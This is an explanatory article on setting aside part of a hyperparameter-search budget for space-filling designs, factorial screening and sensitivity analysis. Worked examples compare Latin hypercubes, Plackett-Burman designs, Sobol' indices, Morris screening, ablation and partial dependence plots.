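# Reserving part of a search budget for space-filling designs and sensitivity analysis

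## Why a successful search explains little about its result

Many engineered systems have settings whose best values nobody can work out from theory, such as the learning rate of a neural network or the temperature of a chemical reactor. An automated search finds good values by trial. A program picks a *configuration* (a value for every setting), runs the system with it and measures the performance. Each such trial is an *evaluation*. Evaluations take time or money, so the search has a *budget*, usually a fixed number of evaluations. When the budget runs out, the program returns the best configuration it found and a *search record*, which lists every configuration it evaluated and the results.

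A *reserve* is the part of the budget used to learn how the settings affect performance instead of to find the best configuration. It is worth keeping because of how efficient searches choose their evaluations.

### How Bayesian optimization spends its budget

Bayesian optimization is a popular method for searches in which each evaluation takes a lot of time or other resources. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes typical conditions in which an evaluation takes hours, the budget allows a few hundred evaluations, and there are no more than about 20 settings. The program first evaluates a set of configurations spread over the search space, often at random. It then fits a *surrogate model* to the results, a statistical model that predicts the performance of any untried configuration and gives a margin of uncertainty around the prediction. An *acquisition function*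 combines the prediction and uncertainty into a single score. The program evaluates the configuration with the highest score, refits the surrogate model with the new result, and repeats until the budget runs out.

The most common acquisition function is *expected improvement*. Suppose the search minimizes a loss, and the best loss so far is 0.10. If the next evaluation gives 0.07, the improvement is 0.03. If it gives 0.10 or worse, the improvement is zero, because the old best is still available. Expected improvement is the average improvement over all possible results, weighted by their probability under the surrogate model.

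Bayesian optimization does explore, but mostly where a candidate might beat the best result so far. If the best loss so far is 0.10 and uncertainty is normally distributed, a candidate with a predicted loss of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.005 has an expected improvement of about 0.010. A candidate with a worse predicted loss, 0.14, but a standard deviation of 0.08 has an expected improvement of about 0.016, so the program evaluates it first. A candidate with a predicted loss of 0.60 and the same standard deviation of 0.08 has an expected improvement of practically zero. Its loss is just as uncertain as that of the candidate at 0.14, but it would have to be far lower than predicted to set a new best, and finding out whether it is 0.5 or 0.7 adds nothing to the expected improvement.

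### The engineer's question

Someone who receives the winning configuration often also wants to know how performance would have changed if a particular setting had been different. A value that uses fewer resources might have done nearly as well, or the setting might not have mattered, in which case the next search can leave it out. *Improving Accuracy of Interpretability Measures in Hyperparameter Optimization via Bayesian Algorithm Execution* (Moosbauer, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2022) gives the lack of such answers as one reason why some machine learning practitioners still tune by hand.

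James Woodward argues that an explanation has to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions" about the outcome, and that it is deeper the more of them it answers (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, 2023). These answers hold only within a range. Hooke's law, for example, correctly gives the force of a spring at various extensions, but only until the spring breaks.

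A search record is weaker material for such an explanation than it looks, because its evaluations are unevenly spread. Each evaluation is a real experiment, in which the program set the values and measured the result. But efficient optimizers concentrate on promising regions and leave the others thinly explored, as Moosbauer, Herbinger and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explaining Hyperparameter Optimization via Partial Dependence Plots*.

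### An example with two settings

Consider a system with two settings, x1 and x2, each of which can take any value from 0 to 1:

Loss = (x1 − 0.8)² + 0.1·x2

The best configuration is x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0, with a loss of 0. From there, moving x1 to 0 raises the loss to 0.64, while moving x2 all the way to 1 raises it only to 0.1. Anyone who can see the formula can tell that x1 affects the loss more than x2 does.

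An engineer who cannot see the formula has to estimate this from evaluations. A common approach is to vary the settings at random over some region, compute the variance of the loss, and work out what share of it each setting accounts for, which is a kind of *sensitivity index*. The loss here is the sum of a term in x1 and a term in x2, so if the settings vary independently, the variance of the loss is the sum of the variances of the two terms.

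If both settings vary uniformly from 0 to 1, each has a variance of 1/12, so the x2 term contributes 0.1² × 1/12, or about 0.00083. For the x1 term, (x1 − 0.8)² averages 0.1733 and its square averages 0.0656, so the variance is 0.0656 − 0.1733², or about 0.0356. x1 therefore accounts for roughly 98% of the total variance.

Now suppose the search has successfully narrowed x1 to between 0.75 and 0.85, while x2 still varies over its whole range. The contribution of x2 is unchanged. But (x1 − 0.8)² now never exceeds 0.0025, and its variance has fallen to about 0.00000056, so the share of x1 is under 0.1%.

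| Region over which the settings vary | Variance from x1 | Variance from x2 | Share due to x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 both from 0 to 1 | 0.0356 | 0.00083 | 97.7% |
| x1 from 0.75 to 0.85, x2 from 0 to 1 | 0.00000056 | 0.00083 | 0.07% |
| x1 from 0.75 to 0.85, x2 from 0 to 0.1 | 0.00000056 | 0.0000083 | 6% |

The bottom row is there because a good search would eventually narrow x2 as well. The ranking stays upside down.

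The system is the same in every row, but the region changed because x1 matters. The search homed in on good values of x1, after which x1 varied too little for its effect to show. An engineer who took the 0.07% at face value might let x1 drift to 0.3 for convenience. The loss would then rise by 0.25, two and a half times the largest increase x2 can cause.

Real records are less extreme than this, since the opening block and the early evaluations lie outside the narrow band. Someone who had exact measurements and knew that the loss was quadratic in x1 could also extend the curve from the band to the whole range. In practice, nobody knows the shape in advance, and if repeated runs of one configuration differ by 0.01, a curve that rises by at most 0.0025 is very hard to see.

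### Which region is the right one?

The 98% and the 0.07% are both correct, because a share of variance depends on the region analysed and the probability distribution over it. Before the analysis begins, the analyst must specify both or, as Hart and Gremaud (2018) note in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, implicitly assume them. The points in a search record follow a distribution that nobody chose for sensitivity analysis.

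A region can be too wide as well as too narrow. Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025), in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, applied seven ways of measuring sensitivity to three environmental simulators and found the choice of ranges to be a crucial step. In a crop model, some combinations of inputs produced implausibly dense foliage, so the team tightened the ranges until the simulated plants looked reasonable. Importance rankings from ranges that are too extreme can differ considerably from those from narrower ranges. According to *Embedding Model-form Uncertainty in Probabilistic Calibration of Digital Twins for Bridges* (2026), physically implausible cases may dominate the variance if a range is too broad, and the analysis understates the setting's influence if the range is too narrow.

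Sometimes the narrow region is the one of interest. In *PED-ANOVA*, Watanabe, Bansal and Hutter (2023) built a test function of four settings whose weights change close to the optimum. The order of importance is x1, x2, x3, x4 over the whole space, but x2, x3, x4, x1 near the optimum. The function itself behaves differently in the two regions, whereas in the two-setting example only the range differs. Watanabe and colleagues also analysed a large benchmark of neural network configurations and concluded that a designer who looks only at importance over the whole space may discard settings that matter among the best configurations.

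An importance figure is therefore close to meaningless without a stated region. It is more useful to report a record's *explanatory coverage*, meaning which "what if this setting had been different" questions an engineer can answer from it, over what region and how precisely. In the middle row of the table, the evaluations cover the full range of x2 but cover x1 only between 0.75 and 0.85, so learning about x1 = 0.3 would require new evaluations.

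### Where a reserve can sit

The reserve can come before the search, as a block of evaluations spread over the whole space. Bayesian optimization already starts with such a block, so the reserve just makes it bigger. The results also go into the surrogate model, so they are of some use to the search. But nobody knows at that stage where the search's result will lie, and the block may leave the area around it nearly unsampled.

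Alternatively, the program can mix the reserve into the search. *mlr3mbo* (2026), which presents a software package for Bayesian optimization, includes an option to ignore the acquisition function at regular intervals, say at every tenth iteration, and evaluate a random configuration instead. An earlier optimizer, SMAC, picked every second configuration at random, according to *Auto-WEKA* (2012). The purpose in both cases was to protect the search against a wrong surrogate model, for instance one that keeps steering it towards a local optimum, and not to explain the result. *mlr3mbo* warns that too many random evaluations can make the search less efficient. Still, any coverage they provide is a by-product of evaluations that people were already willing to run.

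Finally, the engineer can save the reserved evaluations until the search is over and use them to test changes around the winner. This resembles *ablation*, in which an engineer removes or resets one component of a finished system to see how performance changes. In the two-setting example, eight evaluations would be enough. With x2 at 0, setting x1 to 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1 gives losses of 0.64, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.04; with x1 at 0.8, setting x2 to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 gives 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.1. This answers the engineer's question directly, provided that the new values span the full range. Four values between 0.75 and 0.85 would reproduce the original problem.

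The eight evaluations are enough because the two settings do not interact. Changing one setting at a time misses interactions, a standard objection that Newman and colleagues repeat. The answers also hold only around this one winner. *Conditional PED-ANOVA* (2026) cites earlier work in which the importance of settings around a single configuration differed from their importance over the whole space, and which treated the two measures as complementary. Evaluations reserved for the end also come too late to guide the search, though one of them may happen to beat the winner.

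### Forty evaluations out of 200

Suppose a team has 10 settings to choose and can run 200 evaluations, which is well within the conditions that Frazier describes. It reserves 40 evaluations, a fifth of the budget, and leaves 160 for the search. The team could use the reserve at the start to test 40 configurations spread over the space, use it for every fifth evaluation, or save it for the end and try four other values of each setting around the best configuration found.

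Forty evaluations cover little of a ten-dimensional space. If the team splits the range of each setting into a low half and a high half, there are 1,024 combinations of halves, and 40 evaluations can visit at most 40 of them. But the same evaluations can cover each individual setting much better, with 20 in its low half and 20 in its high half.

What the team gives up depends on whether it measures simple or cumulative regret. *Simple regret* is the gap between the best possible performance and that of the configuration finally chosen. *Cumulative regret* is the sum of the gaps for all the configurations evaluated. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, illustrate the difference with two kinds of test. In a medical trial for a severe disease, each wrong treatment harms a patient, so the relevant measure is cumulative regret.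 A cosmetics company that tests several formulas for a cream before selling one cares about the formula it sells and not about poor results during testing, so the relevant measure is simple regret.

A reserve affects the two scores very differently. In the two-setting example, a configuration drawn uniformly from the whole space has an average loss of about 0.22, so 40 of them add nearly 9 to the cumulative regret. Simple regret rises only by as much as those 40 evaluations would otherwise have improved the winner, which may be very little after 160 evaluations. It could even fall if the spread-out evaluations lead the search to a region it would have missed. *Direct Regret Optimization in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) makes the related point that always taking the step with the highest immediate score need not give the lowest regret at the end, so 200 evaluations chosen by expected improvement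 are not guaranteed to beat 160 plus a reserve.

Simple regret is the appropriate measure for a search that has to deliver one good configuration, as *Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement* (2025) also holds. A team that experiments on live customers is closer to the medical trial. The loss from reserving 40 of 200 evaluations is then the difference in performance between the best configuration the team would have found with all 200 and the best it finds with 160 and any help from the other 40. Whether the reserve is worthwhile depends on the size of that loss and on what the 40 evaluations show.

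## What a block of spread-out evaluations can show, and how many it takes

A team with 10 settings and 40 reserved evaluations must first choose 40 configurations to try. Drawing them at random is easy but wasteful, because random points clump. If the range of one setting is divided into 40 equal slices, 40 random values leave 14 or 15 of the slices empty on average. A *space-filling design* avoids such gaps by spreading the configurations evenly over the search space. An *orthogonal design* uses only a low and a high value of each setting, and balances the combinations so that the team can estimate each setting's effect separately from the others.

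### Spreading configurations evenly

To build a *Latin hypercube* of 40 configurations, the program cuts the range of each setting into 40 equal slices and shuffles each setting's slices separately. The first configuration takes the first slice from every shuffled list, the second takes the second, and so on. No two configurations then share a slice of any setting, as *mlr3mbo* points out. If only one setting matters, the 40 evaluations test 40 evenly spaced values of it, even if nobody knew in advance which setting it was. A 6-by-6 grid over two settings takes 36 evaluations but tests only six values of each.

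The guarantee covers each setting separately, not combinations of settings. With four configurations and two settings, the shuffles might produce the slices (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (4, 2), which are well scattered. They might also produce (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), where the two settings always rise together and nobody can separate their effects. Forty configurations will hardly ever line up that badly, but the correlation between two shuffled settings is typically about 0.16, positive or negative. Ten settings make 45 pairs, and a few of those will have correlations well above that size. Many programs therefore generate Latin hypercubes that also keep the closest two configurations as far apart as possible.

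Halton and Sobol' sequences use fixed rules instead of shuffles. For the first setting, a *Halton sequence* counts 1, 2, 3, 4 in binary, reverses the digits and puts them after the binary point, which gives 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8. Each new value falls in a gap left by the earlier ones. The second setting uses base 3 (1/3, 2/3, 1/9, 4/9), the third uses base 5, and so on through the prime numbers. This works well for a few settings but badly for many. The ninth and tenth settings use bases 23 and 29, so their first 22 values are 1/23, 2/23, 3/23, ... and 1/29, 2/29, 3/29, .... In these two settings, more than half the points of a 40-point block therefore lie on a straight line. Scrambling the digits removes most of this pattern.

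A *Sobol' sequence* uses base 2 for every setting but rearranges the digits differently for each. With two settings, the first four points are (0, 0), (1/2, 1/2), (3/4, 1/4) and (1/4, 3/4), one in each quarter of the square. The first 32 points have exactly one value of every setting in each thirty-second of its range, and the next eight have one in each eighth, so a block of 40 has five values in every eighth. The team can also stop early or continue to 64 points without starting again, whereas a Latin hypercube fixes the number of points at the outset.

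### Two values per setting

An orthogonal design tests each setting only at a low and a high value. It measures the *main effect* of each setting, which is the average result at the high value minus the average result at the low value. NIST's *Blocking of full factorial designs*, part of a statistics handbook from the US standards institute, works through an example with three settings. Testing every combination of low (−) and high (+) takes eight evaluations. An experimenter who can run only four might choose the first four rows of this table.

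| | X1 | X2 | X3 | X1 × X3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | − | − | − | + | 33 |
| First half | + | + | − | − | 57 |
| First half | + | − | + | + | 51 |
| First half | − | + | + | − | 59 |
| Fold-over | + | + | + | + | 53 |
| Fold-over | − | − | + | − | 57 |
| Fold-over | − | + | − | + | 41 |
| Fold-over | + | − | − | − | 63 |

The first half is balanced because each setting is high twice and low twice, and in the two evaluations where X1 is high, X2 is high once and low once. The main effect of X2 therefore cancels out of the estimate for X1. The estimated main effects are 8 for X1, 16 for X2 and 10 for X3, so X2 looks like the setting that matters most.

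In fact it matters least. The column X1 × X3 holds the product of the two signs and measures the *interaction* between X1 and X3, which is how much the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In the first four rows, this column is the exact opposite of the X2 column, so any interaction between X1 and X3 shows up in the estimate for X2 with its sign reversed. No analysis of these four results can tell the two apart. Statisticians call this *aliasing* or confounding.

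A *fold-over* repeats the design with every sign reversed, as in the last four rows. This flips the signs of X2 but not those of X1 × X3, because two reversals cancel, so the two columns, which were opposites in the first half, are identical in the second. The fold-over half alone gives main effects of 9, −13 and 3 for X1, X2 and X3, and averaging the two halves gives 8.5, 1.5 and 6.5. The estimates for X2 were 16 in one half (1.5 + 14.5) and −13 in the other (1.5 − 14.5) because each combined its main effect of 1.5 with the interaction of −14.5. The interaction means that raising X1 adds 23 to the result when X3 is low and subtracts 6 when X3 is high. NIST remarks that the other four evaluations would have given similar estimates, which is true of X1 but not of X2.

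### Ten settings in 12 evaluations

With three settings, the fold-over restores the full set of eight combinations, so you save evaluations only when there are more settings. A *fractional factorial* design starts from all the combinations of a few settings and calculates the values of the rest by multiplying their columns, as X3 = −(X1 × X2) does in the first half of the table. The number of evaluations is always a power of two. For 10 settings, NIST lists designs of 16, 32 and 128 evaluations. With 16, main effects alias with two-setting interactions. With 32, main effects no longer alias with those interactions, but the interactions alias with one another. With 128, main effects and two-setting interactions are completely separated.

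*Plackett-Burman designs* use a number of evaluations that is a multiple of four, and the 12-evaluation version can test up to 11 settings. Robin Plackett and Peter Burman devised these designs during the Second World War, when developing an anti-aircraft fuse required them to study many variables at once. *What Can You Find Out from 12 Experimental Runs?* (Box and Bisgaard, 1992) explains how to construct the 12-evaluation version by hand. One writes down a particular row of 11 plus and minus signs, shifts it one place to the right for each new row until there are 11 rows, and adds a row of minus signs. In the six rows where any given column has a plus sign, every other column has three plus signs and three minus signs.

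JMP's *Plackett-Burman Designs*, a teaching page from a maker of statistics software, uses an example that matches the running case. A hypothetical engineering team wants to know which of 10 settings affect the hardness of a polymer. Testing every combination with two values per setting would take 1,024 evaluations, but the team runs only 12. Three settings stand out, with estimates of 7.25 for the amount of filler, 2.75 for the plasticizer and 1.75 for the cooling rate.

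The team has to assume that interactions are negligible, because the estimate of each main effect partly overlaps with the 36 interactions among the other nine settings. In the table of signs, the product of any two columns agrees with any third column in either eight or four of the 12 rows, so a third of every interaction is added to or subtracted from the estimated main effect of each setting outside it. An interaction as large as the one in the NIST example, 14.5, would shift the estimates for eight other settings by almost 5 each, enough to make a setting with no effect look important or to hide one that matters.

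Adding the fold-over brings the total to 24 evaluations and prevents two-setting interactions from biasing any of the 10 main-effect estimates. Stallrich, Singh and colleagues (2025) show in *Powerful Foldover Designs* that in designs with middle values, it also prevents curvature from biasing them, because reversing a value's sign doesn't change its square, just as reversing the signs of two values doesn't change their product. Three-setting interactions do change sign in the fold-over, so they can still bias the estimates.

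A team that stops at 12 evaluations can still learn how settings interact if no more than three of them matter. Box and Bisgaard found that any three columns of the 12-evaluation design contain all eight combinations of low and high, four of them twice. They reanalysed an experiment on defects in car instrument panels, in which an engineer had varied 10 settings over 12 evaluations and three settings stood out. The results formed a complete factorial experiment in those three settings. Box and Bisgaard still call it risky to assume that only main effects count.

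A two-level design cannot show how the loss behaves between the low and high values, however many combinations of them it tests. If a loss depends on x1 as (x1 − 0.5)², it is 0.25 at both x1 = 0 and x1 = 1. The main effect is then zero, and x1 would look irrelevant even if it were the only setting that mattered. NIST recommends adding three to five evaluations at the centre of the ranges. Here they would give a loss of 0, compared with 0.25 at the corners, which proves that the loss is curved in at least one setting but does not identify which. Forty space-filling points would clearly show the valley in x1.

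### Sobol' indices

A main effect compares two values. To describe a setting's influence over its whole range, analysts usually use *Sobol' indices*, named after the same mathematician as the sequence. The example with two settings in the previous section used the simplest kind, a share of variance. Lambert, Helbert and Lauvernet (2025), in *Gradient-based Active Learning with Gaussian Processes for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, give the general definitions. Write Y for performance, Xᵢ for setting i and X₋ᵢ for all the other settings together. The *first-order index* is

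Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

To compute the numerator, one fixes setting i at some value, averages performance over all values of the other settings, and sees how much this average varies as setting i moves through its range. The *total index* is

Tᵢ = 1 − Var(E[Y | X₋ᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Tᵢ is the share of the variance left after subtracting everything the other settings explain without setting i. It includes every interaction involving setting i, so the gap between Tᵢ and Sᵢ measures how much of the setting's influence comes from interactions.

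A system might have two components, A and B, either of which can do the other's job. Its error rate is 10% if at least one is on and 40% if both are off. If each component is on half the time, the four equally likely error rates are 10, 10, 10 and 40, with a variance of 168.75. The average error is 10 with A on and 25 with A off, and the variance of these averages is 56.25. A's first-order index is the ratio of the two variances, 56.25/168.75 = 1/3, and B's is the same by symmetry. The remaining third of the variance comes from their interaction, so each has a total index of 2/3.

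Four evaluations are enough for two components, but with 10 continuous settings the averages have to be estimated by sampling. The standard estimator draws two independent sets of N configurations, A and B. For each setting, it makes another set by copying A and replacing that setting's values with those from B. For d settings, this takes N(d + 2) evaluations. To estimate the total index Tᵢ, the program compares each configuration in A with the copy that differs only in setting i. Half the average squared difference between their results estimates the numerator of Tᵢ.

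N is usually in the hundreds or thousands. With 10 settings, N = 500 requires 500 × 12 = 6,000 evaluations, 30 times the team's entire budget. The 40 reserved evaluations are enough only for N = 3. An average of three squared differences is nearly useless. If the differences are normally distributed, its standard error is about 80% of the quantity it estimates, compared with 6% at N = 500.

### The Morris method

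In 1991 Max Morris proposed a much cheaper way to screen settings. The program starts from a random configuration x, moves one setting by a step Δ and records the *elementary effect*:

EEᵢ = [f(x with setting i raised by Δ) − f(x)] / Δ

The program keeps the changed configuration, changes another setting, and continues until it has changed every setting once. For d settings, this path takes d + 1 evaluations and yields one elementary effect per setting. The program repeats the procedure from r starting points, which takes r(d + 1) evaluations in total, or 33 with 10 settings and r = 3.

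For each setting, the analyst looks at the average size of the elementary effects, ignoring their signs, and at their standard deviation. For the loss (x1 − 0.8)² + 0.1·x2 from the previous section, steps of 0.5 starting from x1 = 0, 0.25 and 0.5 give elementary effects of −1.1, −0.6 and −0.1 for x1. Their average size is 0.6 and their standard deviation is 0.5. Every elementary effect of x2 is 0.1, so their standard deviation is zero. So x1 matters more, and its effect depends on its own value or on the other settings. The method can't distinguish the two, because curvature and interactions both produce a high standard deviation.

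The average has to use absolute values because effects in opposite directions would otherwise cancel. For (x1 − 0.5)², a step from 0 to 0.5 gives −0.5 and a step from 0.5 to 1 gives +0.5, which average to zero. Even with absolute values, three elementary effects per setting are few. If a setting matters only in one corner of the space, all three paths may well miss that corner.

### Forty points and a surrogate model

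The team can learn more from the 40 evaluations by using a surrogate model to predict outcomes between them. It runs a space-filling block, fits the model to the results and carries out the 6,000-evaluation Sobol' calculation on the model's predictions, which take almost no computation. The accuracy of the indices then depends on the accuracy of the model.

Lambert and colleagues tested this on a standard function of 10 settings with known indices, fitting surrogate models to Latin hypercubes of 50 to 500 points. Larger designs generally gave more accurate indices, but accuracy varied a lot between designs of the same size, and a few 50-point designs came close to much larger ones. A block of 40 is smaller than any they tried, so its accuracy would depend heavily on luck. In a separate experiment on functions of up to 15 settings, they allowed 15 evaluations per setting. That was enough for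 a plain Sobol' sequence to give reliable indices for the functions with many settings, though they describe the functions in this experiment as relatively easy to approximate. In the running case, 15 evaluations per setting would mean 150 evaluations, three-quarters of the budget.

Belakaria, Letham and colleagues (2024), in *Active Learning for Derivative-Based Global Sensitivity Analysis with Gaussian Processes*, allowed 35 evaluations, a budget closer to the reserve. They estimated a related index, based on how steeply performance changes with each setting on average over the space. On test functions of 15 and 20 settings, adding evenly spread points barely reduced the error. Points the program chose for their value to the analysis reduced it much more, and a later section covers this approach. The running case has fewer settings and slightly more evaluations. Its 40 points seem likely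 to separate a dominant setting from a negligible one, but unlikely to reliably rank two settings with indices of 0.15 and 0.10.

The team can at least check how well its surrogate model predicts. It leaves out each of the 40 results in turn, predicts it from the other 39, and adds up the squared errors. It then divides this total by the sum of the squared deviations of the results from their average, and subtracts the ratio from 1. The score is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for a model that does no better than guessing the average. The team can still compute sensitivity indices from a model that scores near 0, but they describe the model rather than the system.

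For 10 settings, the costs compare as follows. The last row but one is the fractional factorial that separates all two-setting interactions.

| Method | Evaluations | What the team can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation around the winner | 10 | Effect of each single change at the winner |
| Plackett-Burman design | 12 | Main effects, if interactions are small |
| Plackett-Burman design with fold-over | 24 | Main effects, clear of two-setting interactions |
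| Morris method, r = 3 | 33 | Average size and variability of each setting's effect |
| Space-filling block with surrogate model | 40 | Approximate curves and Sobol' indices |
| Fractional factorial | 128 | Main effects and two-setting interactions |
| Direct Sobol' estimate, N = 500 | 6,000 | First-order and total indices |

### What 40 points miss

Forty points cover each single setting well but reach at most 4% of the 1,024 combinations of low and high halves. How much the gaps matter depends on how many settings act together. Two settings have four combinations of halves, with 10 points in each on average, and three settings have eight, with five in each. Six settings have 64 combinations, of which at least 24 stay empty. A block of 40 can therefore give a fair picture of single settings and some idea of strong interactions between pairs. If performance depends on a particular combination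 of six settings, the block probably won't show it.

A formula for 10 settings that has one constant, a slope and a curvature for each setting, and an interaction for each of the 45 pairs has 66 coefficients, which 40 results cannot determine. A surrogate model can make predictions from so few results only because it assumes that performance changes smoothly and that many of the possible effects are small. Where those assumptions are wrong, the results in the block cannot correct them.

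The block can also miss narrow peaks. If good performance requires one setting to lie in a particular tenth of its range, a Latin hypercube of 40 puts about four points there. If it requires three settings each to lie in a particular 30% of their ranges, the good region fills 2.7% of the space, and 40 random points miss it about one time in three. If all 10 settings have to be in the correct half of their ranges, the chance of missing it is 96%. The search may well find a peak that the block missed, since it follows improvements step by step. An engineer who judges importance from the block alone would then be describing only the region around the peak.

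### Noise

Repeated evaluations of the same configuration often give different results, for instance because the random seed differs. Suppose the results are error rates with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. An ablation compares one evaluation with another, so the difference has a standard error of 1.4 points. In a 12-evaluation Plackett-Burman design, each main effect is the difference between two averages of six results, and its standard error is 0.58 points. The design achieves this by using every result to estimate the effects of all 10 settings. To reach the same precision by changing one setting at a time, the team would have to evaluate the starting configuration and each of the 10 changed ones six times, for a total of 66 evaluations instead of 12. With the fold-over, the standard error falls to 0.41 points.

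These figures help only if the team knows how large the noise is. Repeats of one configuration measure it directly, whatever the true shape of the system. Stallrich and colleagues proved that a fold-over also provides some information about the noise, regardless of which two-setting interactions exist. They used this in a chemical experiment with eight settings and only 20 evaluations, without knowing beforehand how many interactions to expect. For 10 settings and 24 evaluations, their formula gives two degrees of freedom (independent pieces of information about the noise). With only two, a main effect must exceed about 1.8 points to be significant at the usual 95% level. Five repeats at the centre raise the degrees of freedom to six and lower the threshold to about 1 point, and they also serve as the curvature check.

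A space-filling block normally contains no repeats, so the surrogate model must estimate how much of the variation is noise from 40 scattered results. Noise also affects the direct Sobol' estimator, because it adds to every squared difference. In the example with two settings, the variance of the loss is 0.036. If repeated evaluations varied with a standard deviation of 0.05, a third setting with no effect would get a total index of about 6%, more than the true 2% for x2.

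### Changing the winner one setting at a time

Ablation needs only 10 evaluations in the running case, one for each setting the team resets. It is a form of what Belakaria and colleagues call local sensitivity analysis, as opposed to global analysis, which covers the whole space.

The two interchangeable components show how badly a missed interaction can mislead. In the winning configuration both are on, and the error is 10%. It stays at 10% when the team switches off either A or B alone, so the ablation table shows an effect of zero for each. Someone who removes both on that basis gets an error of 40%. Both entries in the table are correct, but adding them doesn't give the effect of removing both components.

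Testing every pair of changes would reveal the problem, but it would take 45 more evaluations, which exceeds the whole reserve, and would still miss a group of three interchangeable components. A Plackett-Burman design can find the pair in 12 evaluations because every two settings appear in all four combinations, three times each. The average error is 25% with A off and 10% with A on, a main effect of 15 points, and the same holds for B. The 12 evaluations also produce a spurious effect of 5 points for each of the eight other settings, which is a third of the interaction between A and B. The fold-over removes these spurious effects.

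Global designs have the opposite weakness, because their main effects are averages over configurations that nobody would use. Which parameters matter most can change near the optimum, as it does in the test function from the previous section. An engineer who wants to simplify the finished system needs to know which parameters matter in the best configuration found.

Ablation also has to start from an unbiased measurement of the winner. The search picked that configuration because its result was the best, and when results are noisy, the best one usually overstates the configuration's true performance. If 20 configurations are equally good and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of their 20 results is on average 1.9 points too good. Harmless changes would then look harmful by 1.9 points on average. Evaluating the winner once more and comparing the changes with the new result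 removes this bias.

Forty evaluations are enough for both kinds of analysis. Before the search, the team could run 24 in a Plackett-Burman design with its fold-over and five at the centre. It could keep the other 11 for the end, to repeat the winner and reset each setting once. However, the search would then begin with a surrogate model fitted only to extreme values and the exact middle. *mlr3mbo* warns that initial points with poor coverage can spoil the model and the choices based on it. A team that worries more about this, or wants curves instead of two-point comparisons, could replace the first 29 evaluations with a space-filling block and keep the 11 at the end.

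## Explanations drawn from the search record without a reserve

The main alternative to a reserve is to use all 200 evaluations for the search and analyse the record afterwards. The analysis needs some computing but no further evaluations.

### Partial dependence plots

A *partial dependence plot* shows how average predicted performance changes with one setting. To draw it for x1, the program takes, say, 1,000 random combinations of the other settings. For each combination, it varies x1 across its range and records the surrogate model's predictions as a curve. The plot is the average of these curves.

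Moosbauer and colleagues trace the bias in such plots to this average. Because the random combinations cover the space evenly and the search's evaluations do not, many of the curves run through regions where the model had few results to learn from. The average gives these curves the same weight as those from well-explored regions.

The first remedy is a confidence band. The surrogate model gives a variance with every prediction, and the program averages these variances over all the curves at each value of x1.

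The second remedy is to split the space. Suppose the model's predictions have a standard deviation of 0.01 where x2 is below 0.5 and 0.2 where it is above. The average variance is 0.02, so the 95% band for the whole space is ±0.28. If the program draws separate plots for the two halves, the bands are ±0.02 and ±0.39. A tree algorithm finds such splits. It tries every threshold on every setting except the one being plotted, and picks the split that best groups curves with similar uncertainty. It then splits each subregion in the same way. The engineer reads the plot for the subregion that contains the winner.

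Splitting adds no information about the system. The plot for the whole space is a weighted average of the subregion plots, so the narrow band in one half comes with a wider band in the other. Because the algorithm never splits on x1, each plot still covers the full range of x1, including values the search hardly tried.

### How well the splitting works

Moosbauer and colleagues first tested the method on a standard mathematical function with 3, 5 or 8 settings. The searches had budgets of 80, 150 and 250 evaluations, began with four random configurations per setting, and ran 30 times each. They also varied how strongly the acquisition function favoured exploration. Searches that spread their evaluations more evenly produced narrower bands and plots that better matched the true curves. One split narrowed the band around the winner's subregion by up to 20% on average, and three splits by up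 to 37%.

A narrow band is only useful if the true curve lies inside it. The team also computed a likelihood score, which penalizes a plot for missing the true curve by more than its band allows. This score improved in most cases, but by much less than the width did. In the most concentrated searches with 3 and 5 settings, it sometimes got slightly worse, so in those cases the bands were narrower but not more trustworthy.

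The second experiment is similar to the running case. The team tuned seven settings of a neural network on 35 classification tasks. Each search used 200 evaluations, and the first 14 were random. After six splits, the bands in the winner's subregion were 31% to 52% narrower on average, depending on the setting, and 51% to 62% narrower at the winner's own value. The likelihood score improved by 12% to 25%, with large differences between tasks.

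In one run, on a dataset called *shuttle*, the plot for the whole space showed the average error rising with the maximum number of units in the network, when the true average error fell. An engineer who trusted the plot would have made the network smaller and, on average, increased its error. The band was wide enough to serve as a warning, but it did not show the true direction. After six splits, the plot for the winner's subregion was close to the truth.

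To find out which plots were right, the team compared them with the true curves. It got those curves from a model fitted to 2,000 randomly drawn configurations per task, ten times the search budget. An engineer who has only the search record can't make that comparison.

Moosbauer and colleagues also point out that a plot of one setting hides interactions, and that the method explains the surrogate model, which may not match the system's behavior. They leave open how to check the model's quality first, and how to choose further experiments if the user can run any. Some of them later studied the second question.

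### Functional ANOVA

*Functional ANOVA* (analysis of variance) replaces the curve with a number, which for a single setting is its first-order Sobol' index, calculated on a surrogate model. *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets* (2017) describes the usual procedure. The program collects configurations and their results and fits a random forest (a set of decision trees) to them. It then splits the variance of each tree's predictions into a part for each setting and a part for each group of settings.

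The calculation weights every part of the space by its volume, however few evaluations it contains. This suits questions about the whole space, but it relies on the forest's predictions even where there are few evaluations. A decision tree divides the space into boxes and predicts a single value for each box. In the example with two settings, suppose the record covers x1 only from 0.75 to 0.85. The leftmost box then stretches from about 0.75 down to 0. When x1 is 0, its true contribution to the loss is 0.64, but the forest predicts at most 0.0025, so x1 looks unimportant over the whole range.

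Garouani and Barhrhouj (2025), in *From Black-Box Tuning to Guided Optimization via Hyperparameters Interaction Analysis*, say that functional ANOVA needs a large and representative sample. Their method avoids new evaluations by finding datasets similar to the new one in a library of more than nine million evaluated machine learning pipelines and fitting the surrogate model to those results. This works only if similar datasets respond to the settings in similar ways. It also requires an existing library, which a team with a new kind of reactor would not have.

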